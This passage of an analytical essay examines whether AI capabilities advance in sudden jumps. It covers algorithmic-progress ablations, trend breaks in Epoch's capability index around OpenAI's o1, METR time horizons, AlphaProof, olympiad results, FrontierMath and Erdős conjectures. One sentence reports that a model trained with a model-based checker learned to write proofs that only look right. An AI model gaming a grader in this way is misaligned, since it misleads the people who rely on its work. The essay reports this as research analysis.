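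The distinction may also matter less than it seems. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts, so it would fail any practical test of pass@k. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the task 36% of the time. Users would see a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues, with theory and experiments, that training on solvable parts lets a model build solutions that the original never produced.

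The limit on a sudden jump is probably somewhere between the two positions. The model learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails, so each round of training can reach only slightly beyond what the model already does. This makes a large first gain followed by slower ones more likely, unless developers keep finding problems of the right difficulty. But there may be a lot left to gain. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms on competition mathematics. For all six, the trained model's score on one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the original model's score on 256 attempts. A better algorithm could close part of that gap quickly without a better base model. Some of the gap must come from lucky guesses, so 40 points overstates the possible gain.

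### Inventions that grow with scale

Search experiments cover only one kind of improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* applied the same approach to the methods used to train language models. The paper replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy.

Most of the individual changes since the first Transformers made little difference. None gave more than about a twofold improvement, and many gave less than 1.5-fold. Their effects also overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM networks, multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Someone who measures a new method alone and multiplies its gain by all the others will therefore overestimate the combined improvement.

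Two changes became more valuable as training runs grew: the replacement of LSTMs by Transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. Together they account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that the study could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The study estimates that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and that the first Transformers would have had a 352-fold advantage at 2023 levels.

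Those figures are extrapolations. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million adjustable values, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error at frontier scale. The total is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues had estimated that all the inventions from 2012 to 2023 made training 22,000 times as efficient, while this study reconstructs a gain of 3,360 times. At a growth rate of 15-fold a year, the smaller gain equals 3.0 years of progress instead of 3.7.

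The study concludes that progress in algorithms has been "more punctuated" than smooth trend lines suggest. But for developers who adopted the Transformer early, most of the benefit arrived gradually, because its advantage grew with the size of the training runs they could afford. This gradual gain could even be mistaken for a series of new inventions. The efficiency of ever-larger modern models seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

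An invention of this kind would look sudden if developers overlooked it at first. For example, a training method might be half as efficient as the standard one in a test run of 10^18 operations, but its relative efficiency might triple with every hundredfold increase in compute. A laboratory that tests it at 10^18 operations will probably abandon it. At 10^20 operations it would be 1.5 times as efficient as the standard method, at 10^22 4.5 times, and at 10^26 about 40 times. If someone later tries it at 10^26, the first result will be about 16 months ahead of the trend, again assuming 15-fold growth a year. Researchers could have predicted the advantage by testing both methods at several sizes and comparing how quickly they improve, but such tests are expensive, and few laboratories will pay for them after a bad result at small scale.

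## Reasoning models and the break in the capability trend

Ablations can't show whether a new method moved AI as a whole ahead of its trend, because other companies may have been making similar gains in other ways. To find out, researchers need scores on the same scale for many models from before and after the method appeared. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, is the best-measured such case in general-purpose AI.

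The most useful scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

No single benchmark works well for several years, because early models fail almost every question on a hard test and later models answer almost every question on an easy one. Epoch AI gets around this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models together. In its index for mathematics, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

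1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, a model one unit better 73% of the time, and a model two units better 88% of the time. Epoch AI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the known results at once, so it can compare two models even if they have taken few of the same tests.

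### Two lines instead of one

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of whether progress had sped up used four measures: the ECI, the mathematics index, METR's time horizon, and an index built from WeirdML, the machine-learning coding test. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five steepened continuously, ranging from a slight upward curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

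A curve with more adjustable numbers can usually fit old data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, used it to predict scores over the next six months, and recorded the errors. It then added the next model and repeated the process. It also tried four ways of preparing the data and checked whether leaving out a few results would change which curve forecast best.

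The pair of lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved about two to three times as fast, which is both a level shift and a slope change by the definitions used here.

However, several of the steadily steepening curves fit nearly as well. A smooth curve can hide a sudden step, just as fitting a hyperbola to the size of Royal Navy ships made the jumps disappear. The study is therefore strong evidence that progress sped up after 2023, but weaker evidence that it sped up in one sudden step.

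A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their recent training at such conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real break could easily have gone unnoticed.

The three measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Companies have worked hardest on these subjects, and reinforcement learning works best on them. People who expect gradual progress predicted this pattern, and it means the acceleration may be much smaller in work that is hard to check.

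### How far ahead of the trend was o1?

The size of the step can be expressed in years of earlier progress using ECI scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with 130.0, and the full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, a gain of 12.7 points in half a year. Epoch AI's estimates of the earlier rate range from about 6 to 8 points a year, so ordinary progress would have added 3 or 4 points. The other 9 or 10 points equal 1.1 to 1.6 years of progress at the earlier rate.

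This calculation depends heavily on two models, and both make the step look larger. A fairer method compares the trend lines that Epoch AI fitted to data from September 2026. The line for non-reasoning models rises by 6.4 points a year and stood at 132.6 on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released the first versions of o1. The line for reasoning models starts that day at 137.3. The 4.7-point gap equals about 0.7 years of progress at the non-reasoning models' rate.

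| Comparison | Points above the earlier trend | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| The two fitted lines on 12 September 2024 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| o1-mini in September 2024, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| o1 in December 2024, compared with the non-reasoning line | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| o1 in December 2024, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.7 to 9.7 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

At 6.4 points a year, o1's lead in the last row is 9.5 points. About 4.7 of these come from the one-off step, and another 2.0 come from three months of progress at the new, faster rate. The remaining 2.8 come from chance in which models were compared, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a little below its trend line and o1 a little above its own. The one-off step was therefore probably worth eight or nine months, and the larger figures also include early progress at the faster rate.

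The first reasoning models didn't score far enough above the trend to prove a break by themselves. o1-mini scored 136.6, which is within Epoch AI's 90% range of about 127 to 138 for a new non-reasoning model in mid-September 2024. The full o1 scored more than three points above the range for December.

### The step in units of training compute

Epoch AI had already estimated the size of the step in a different way, by working out how much more training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. It first fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark score for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then found the compute at which an ordinary model on that curve would reach the reasoning model's score, and divided this by the compute of the ordinary model on which the reasoning model was probably based.

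Suppose a tenfold increase in compute takes models from 50% to 70% on some test, and another tenfold increase takes them to about 84%. If the ordinary model scores 50%, the compute-equivalent gain is 10 if its reasoning version scores 70%, and 100 if it scores 84%. A small error in the score can change the estimate a lot. A result of 75% instead of 70% would double it to about 20.

Epoch AI applied this method to science questions and two sets of competition mathematics, using several OpenAI reasoning models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Individual results ranged from about 1, meaning no gain, to about 100, equivalent to 1.7 years of progress if effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

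The central estimate of 10, worth 0.85 years, is close to the 0.7 years between the two ECI lines. This agreement is encouraging because one method uses scores over time and the other uses training compute, but it could be partly a coincidence. The larger estimates of 1.1 to 1.6 years would correspond to gains of about 20 to 76, which are also within Epoch AI's range.

Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in its estimate. It had few models to work with, the test questions may have been in some models' training data, and nobody outside the companies knows for certain which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The fitted curve also overstates the effect of extra compute, because it includes the effect of other improvements to newer models in the same family. The true gain from reasoning could therefore be larger than estimated.

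The Claude models also help to separate the effect of training from that of thinking time, because users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI found that the two contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each is worth a factor of about 3.2, or five months of progress. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, and switching it on multiplied the length by another 10 to 20. A company that could not afford such long answers would have received only about half of the jump.

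The gain was broad but uneven. Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks it had. Scores hardly improved on about a tenth of the benchmarks, but rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning helped very little with creative fiction or with guessing where a photograph was taken. Ease of checking does not fully explain where reasoning helps, since several reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model with a reputation for good writing, on a test of open-ended creative answers.

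### Did progress speed up before o1?

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI raises a problem for this account. It fitted a line with a single bend to the record ECI scores up to December 2025. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the whole interval falls before o1's release. Other people have fitted similar lines to METR's time horizons and placed the bend in February or March 2024.

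Part of this mismatch comes from the shape of the curve. Epoch AI required the two halves of its line to meet at the bend, so the line couldn't step upward. When such a line meets data that do contain a step, it has to start climbing early in order to reach the higher scores in time. The two lines from the September 2026 data show how early. If one extends the reasoning line backwards, it meets the other line at a distance of

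step ÷ difference in slopes = 4.7 ÷ (14.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.6 years

before September 2024, which is the beginning of February. A bend in the spring of 2024 is therefore roughly what this method would find even if nothing had changed until o1 arrived.

But progress does seem to have sped up before o1. The best non-reasoning models barely improved on the ECI between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5). Over the next twelve months they gained 11 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5. The first 3.5 of those points came with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The average of 6.4 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with a fast one.

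The flat year may not be entirely real. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points either way, and a version released three months later scored only 121.9. Some of the later gains may also have come from training on the output of reasoning models. Epoch AI suspects, for instance, that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 this way, because it did unusually well on competition mathematics. This can't explain the gains made before September 2024, unless companies were already training on the output of unreleased reasoning models.

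If ordinary models were improving by 11 points a year by then, o1's lead was smaller but still equal to about 0.7 years of progress. The best non-reasoning model in December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2, which was 7.5 points below o1.

METR's time horizons make o1 look less important. In the figures from Epoch AI's earlier analysis, Claude 3 Opus could complete tasks of about 6 minutes in February 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, managed 19 minutes in June, and a new version managed 30 in October. The preview of o1 managed 22 minutes and the full o1 managed 39. METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, which would raise the October record of 30 minutes to about 35 by mid-December. The full o1 was therefore very close to trend, although its uncertainty interval, at roughly 90%, runs from 18 to 84 minutes.

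The break in METR's figures is a change in the growth rate. The best models reached 91 minutes in April 2025, 137 in August and 289 in November. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, half the original figure. Epoch AI fitted a trend to METR's data and found a smaller change, dated to October 2024, with progress about 40% faster afterwards. METR's tasks are mostly programming, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming for its time. Some observers suspect that Anthropic had already trained it with reinforcement learning on code that a program could check. If so, the method behind o1 was improving ordinary models before it produced the first reasoning model.

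Within a few months, companies began using much more reinforcement learning, their models began writing out long reasoning, and test-time compute rose sharply. Epoch AI doesn't claim that its April study separates these possible causes of the break. Larger training runs are a less likely explanation. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the year's improvements had come largely without them. Their example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, on which the best score rose from about 5% to 25% in that time.

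Reinforcement learning may also explain why capabilities improved faster after the initial jump. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on this stage of training for R1, by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on the first stage of training a model. Companies could therefore increase the new kind of training many times over without building anything new. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 used about 10% as much compute as the model's initial training. A slide from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 implied about 100% for that model. This resembles Go after 2006, when a new method gave programmers a use for computing power they already had.

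The evidence best supports a real but modest jump in capability with o1, on top of an acceleration that had probably begun a few months earlier. This fits Christiano's view well, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks like the weaker forerunner he would expect.

### Two years on a straight line

Since September 2024, the ECI record has risen by 14 to 16 points a year, depending on the fit. Thirteen reasoning models set new records between o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. All were within about 2.2 points of Epoch AI's straight-line fit, a gap equal to less than two months of progress at the new rate. No public model had beaten Fable 5 when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September.

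A second step as large as the first would have been hard to see in a single model. Epoch AI's line passes through 165.3 in early September 2026, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8 for the next record. Adding another 4.7 points would give 170.0, still inside the range. Those points also represent less time than before, only four months of progress at 14 points a year. The data therefore rule out a second step much larger than o1's, but one of similar size could have occurred in the most recent models.

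*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) predicted that the fast period would end unless another breakthrough came along. It models AI capability as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and the reasoning added to it. Reasoning improves quickly while it is new, which can make the combination look like steady exponential growth, but the paper expects these gains to level off in the near future. Both this model and a plain exponential curve can reproduce the general shape of METR's data. By September 2026, the ECI showed no sign of the slowdown.

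METR's investigation of Anthropic found that benchmark scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. This suggests a second change of slope, though not a second step from a new search method. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

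The acceleration looks smaller across the industry. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and that the main estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method. METR also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

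Epoch AI's public scores suggest how both findings could be right. A company that catches up and takes the lead will improve faster than the record does. Anthropic's best public model was about three points behind the record at the end of September 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. Its scores rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then by about 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.

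These rates depend heavily on the end date. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose at 18 points a year, which looks like a clear acceleration. The rate falls to 13.5 if the period is extended to 1 September, because no new public record was set after June. METR could see unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training in those months, so its evidence is better in this respect. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative before the report was published, and METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

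A narrower measure shows a second break more clearly. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' judgement about research experiments with that of human experts, and expresses the result as a compute multiplier. It tests a break at every release date with at least three models on each side, fits separate lines before and after it, and keeps the date that improves the fit most, which was December 2025. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before then and every 3 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months). Searching many dates makes it easier to find a break by chance, and there were few models on either side. Still, the change in speed is large, and the overall ECI record was almost exactly on its trend line that month. A skill that matters for AI research could therefore start improving much faster without a visible jump in a general index.

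It is also uncertain how much of the faster trend carries over from tests to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier and success is harder to judge. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict if extended. Four months of data from one company can't show whether real work sped up when o1 arrived, because there are no comparable figures from before 2024. But the data do suggest that a year of progress on the ECI may amount to considerably less than a year of progress in the laboratory.

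## Results in mathematics

In mathematics, as in Go, a program can check whether an attempt has succeeded. Each step of a proof has to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. An AI system can therefore try ten thousand proofs of a statement, keep any that pass and train on them, with almost no risk of learning from a false proof.

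Even after Lean checks a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives the example of a problem that uses the word "density", which has several definitions. A proof-searching program disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the problem is still open under a third.

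### How AlphaProof finds a proof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies the method behind AlphaZero to Lean. A position in Go corresponds to what remains to be proved, and a move corresponds to one step of a proof. AlphaProof needed a huge supply of practice problems, but people had written few in Lean, so DeepMind used a language model to translate ordinary problems into 80 million formal statements (Nature Asia, 2025). The translations didn't have to be accurate, because Lean can check a proof of a mistranslated problem too. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the statements and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted.

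Suppose the task is to show that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. AlphaProof would work roughly like this:

1. It starts from a Lean version of the statement: if a and b are odd, then a + b is even.
2. Its network suggests several possible next steps, such as writing a as 2m + 1 and b as 2n + 1.
3. Lean carries out each suggestion, rejects any that break the rules, and returns what is left to prove. Here that is the claim that 2m + 2n + 2 is even.
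4. The search continues from the most promising of these results. One suggestion is to name m + n + 1 as half of the total, which leaves a line of algebra that Lean can finish by itself.
5. Lean checks the complete proof from start to finish.

In Go, a program needs only one good move per turn. A step in a proof may split the problem into several cases, and the program must prove them all, so the search has to score the step by its hardest case.

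If the search fails, AlphaProof generates variants of the problem and learns from them, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind's Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score*. For a claim about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones. AlphaProof trains on the variants it proves, which improves its suggestions for the original problem. Its test-time compute therefore includes training during the exam, whereas AlphaGo Zero did all its learning before a match.

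The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the 2024 problems, which is silver-medal standard. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem and AlphaProof solved three others, including one that only five contestants solved. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

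### Proofs in plain English

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a language model that read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English, without using Lean.

| System | Problems solved | Points out of 42 | Time | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | 4 | 28 | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both mathematicians and former gold medallists |
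| Google's Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | 5 | 35 | Within contest time | The olympiad's own coordinators |
| OpenAI's experimental reasoning model, 2025 | 5 | 35 | Within contest time | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI |

A gold medal required 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Neither company disclosed how much compute it used in 2025, and it can't be inferred from the time limit, because a model can follow many lines of reasoning at once.

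A proof in English can cite a known theorem in one line, but a proof in Lean can use that theorem only if someone has already formalised it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that settled a famous question about distances between points. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep result that the original had cited. An English proof, however, needs an expert to check it. A developer who lets another model do the checking may train a system to write proofs that only look right, as happened when DeepSeek rewarded individual reasoning steps.

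The two methods are now merging. OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, came with a proof in Lean, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To "Millennium Prize Math Problem" In Just 88 Hours* (2026).

Two methods together made AI progress at the olympiad smoother than either would have alone. AlphaProof's planning brought the best AI score to one point below gold in 2024, and a quite different method passed the gold threshold the following year. Without AlphaProof, the gold medals would have looked much more like a jump. This is one way that many people looking for improvements, as Christiano describes, can produce a steady trend even if each method arrives suddenly.

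### The olympiad wager

The 2025 results also settled the wager between Yudkowsky and Christiano. In late 2021 and early 2022, they had each estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win an olympiad gold medal by 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem under contest conditions. Both 2025 systems failed on problem 6, the hardest that year, so he did better on that forecast.

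Yudkowsky gave the gold medal about twice the probability that Christiano did, though both had thought it unlikely. Someone who had trusted them equally should therefore now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is a modest change.

The wager tested how fast AI would improve at mathematics, not whether it would improve suddenly. Christiano underestimated the speed, but a weaker forerunner did appear, as his view predicts, and it fell one point short of gold. In a sudden jump, a program would have solved one or two problems one summer and won gold the next. The scores do understate how much changed between the forerunner and the 2025 systems, which took hours instead of days and no longer needed people to translate the problems. Still, Yudkowsky's win is better evidence for short timelines than for sudden jumps.

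### Three scores on FrontierMath

With five of the six olympiad problems solved, only one was left to measure further progress. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, extends to much harder ones. Its hardest part, Tier 4, includes problems that would take a specialist several days. A program marks the model's exact answer, such as a number or a formula, and no proof is required.

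The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025, and 48% in May 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 97.6%. AI systems have now solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI considers the test saturated, as Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported.

Percentages distort the pace of this progress, because a test has the most room to show improvement when a model is getting about half the problems right. Log-odds correct for this. For a score p, they are

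ln(p / (1 − p))

which is 0 at a score of 50%. If every problem were equally hard, a model whose ability rose steadily would gain the same amount of log-odds each month. Starting at 5% and adding one unit at a time, its scores would be 13%, 28%, 51%, 74%, 89% and 96%. The percentages seem to speed up and then slow down, although the model's progress never changes.

| Result on Tier 4 | Problem set | Score | Log-odds |
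|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | −0.5 |
| Record in May 2026 | Original | 48% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | About 75% | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 87.8% | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% | 3.7 |

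The ten-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra is larger in log-odds than the 25-point gap between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. The record rose by 2.9 log-odds units in the ten months to May 2026 and by another 3.8 in the next four months, which looks like a dramatic acceleration, to about 3.3 times the earlier rate.

### Why the acceleration is uncertain

But the problems changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven more. A model that solves a faulty problem correctly may get no credit for it. If all 19 faults had that effect, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original set. Some faults were probably less serious. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting the faults generally raised scores without greatly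 changing the ranking of the models.

GPT-5.5's scores give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The model scored 35.4% on the original set, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and about 75% on the corrected set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That is a gain of 1.7 in log-odds with no change in the model, although the two tests may have used different settings. Subtracting 1.7 from the gain over the last four months leaves 2.1 units, or about 1.8 times the earlier pace.

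The last score is also imprecise. Two of the 43 corrected problems are public and don't count, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. If GPT-6 Astra had missed one more problem, its log-odds would have been 3.0 instead of 3.7, and a perfect score would have made them infinite. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would get at least 40 right about 7% of the time. If that was Astra's true level, its log-odds were 2.2, and the pace after May was half the earlier pace. The data are therefore consistent with either a slowdown or a large acceleration.

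On the corrected set of problems, Astra solved four more than Claude Fable 5, which had come out about three months earlier. Comparing both models on the same set avoids the effect of the correction. The improvement is substantial, but the set was too small and too close to fully solved to measure it well.

Leaked answers could also have inflated the scores, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 problems that counted in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. The results show no sign of this. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

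### Does one method explain the rise?

No single invention seems to account for the whole rise from 5% to 98%. OpenAI attributes Astra to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and has published no ablation that separates them. Anthropic's scores rose at about the same time as OpenAI's. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, a few months before Fable 5 reached 88%, though part of that difference comes from the corrected problems. It's simpler to suppose that both companies were scaling up the training and long reasoning that had already worked in earlier models than that they had copied the same secret method.

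Repeated attempts don't explain the rise either. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that 32 runs of GPT-5 on the easier tiers solved 46% of the problems between them. Other systems had solved all but one of those. More attempts soon stopped helping, so later models must have improved in some other way. Tools made more difference. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that none of the others did.

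Longer reasoning probably contributed as well. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Some attempts on open problems now use far more. Claude recently improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. This took about 60 copies of Claude, working together, a day and a half and 31 million output tokens, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). That is nearly a thousand times as many tokens as DeepSeek first allowed R1-Zero for an answer.

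Splitting the work among copies of an agent may matter less than it seems. On OEIS Open, an earlier benchmark of open conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom mention, a basic agent solved the same share of problems as one that could delegate tasks to copies of itself and keep notes. Giving the agent a large library of mathematics papers made no difference either. If a planning method caused a jump, removing it should lower the share of problems solved, though a stronger model might make more use of these features.

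A general breakthrough in planning should improve other kinds of work about as much as it improves mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record score of 170 on a version of the ECI that covers only mathematics. On the software engineering version, Astra scored 164, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Programming also requires long plans and has many reliable tests, so Astra's lead in mathematics looks more like the result of extra effort on mathematics than of a new general ability.

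### Problems nobody had solved

Every FrontierMath problem has an answer its author already knows, whereas an open problem may need an idea nobody has had, or may be beyond current mathematics. To measure progress on open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the ones he found most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt, $300 of compute and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

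GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra had solved nearly all of Tier 4, but its score here was slightly below the 5% that the best model scored on Tier 4 when that test launched.

Epoch AI also let Astra make further attempts, often with a larger budget. Across all attempts, it solved five of the conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000.

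| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74, about colouring infinite graphs | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, about prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, about sets with distinct sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, about trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, about the number of edges in graphs | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt, usually cheaply, but all 172 completed attempts at 56 others failed. If each of these attempts had had a 10% chance of success, about 17 should have worked. A few more attempts of this kind are therefore very unlikely to solve most of the remaining problems, though a much larger search might still solve some. Spending about eleven times as much as in the official run added only three solutions, one of which Astra had already found in the official run at a cost above the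 $300 limit.

Astra disproved Conjecture 1, which Erdős made in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 is one example, and 3, 5, 6, 7 is another, with a slightly smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that for any fraction, however small, some large set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

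A test with a fixed budget avoids several problems with announcements by AI companies. Adamczewski and Bloom note, following the mathematician Terence Tao, that companies report successes and not failures, and often leave out the cost and how much help people gave. Readers can't work out a success rate without knowing how many problems were attempted. Announcements can also make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is, because nobody may have tried older models on the same problems. After OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, people found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable could prove at least one of the same results in an ordinary chat, according to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Knowing that a problem is solvable helps people decide where to look, but the older models could evidently do more than people had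 tried to do with them.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's own page, listed 17 of the 68 Erdős problems as solved by 29 October 2026, up from five. Many of the solutions came in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before September. The increase would be a striking jump if the conditions were the same, but the $300 limit didn't apply to OpenAI's work, so the count doesn't show how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from heavier spending. The official run keeps the limit, so the case for a jump will be much stronger if a later model solves 17 there.

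### Where no program can check the work

Mathematics also includes work that no program can check. Lean can confirm a proof, but it can't identify a good question or recognise an important idea. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate statement than to prove it. A system could solve all 68 Erdős conjectures without showing that it can do this kind of work.

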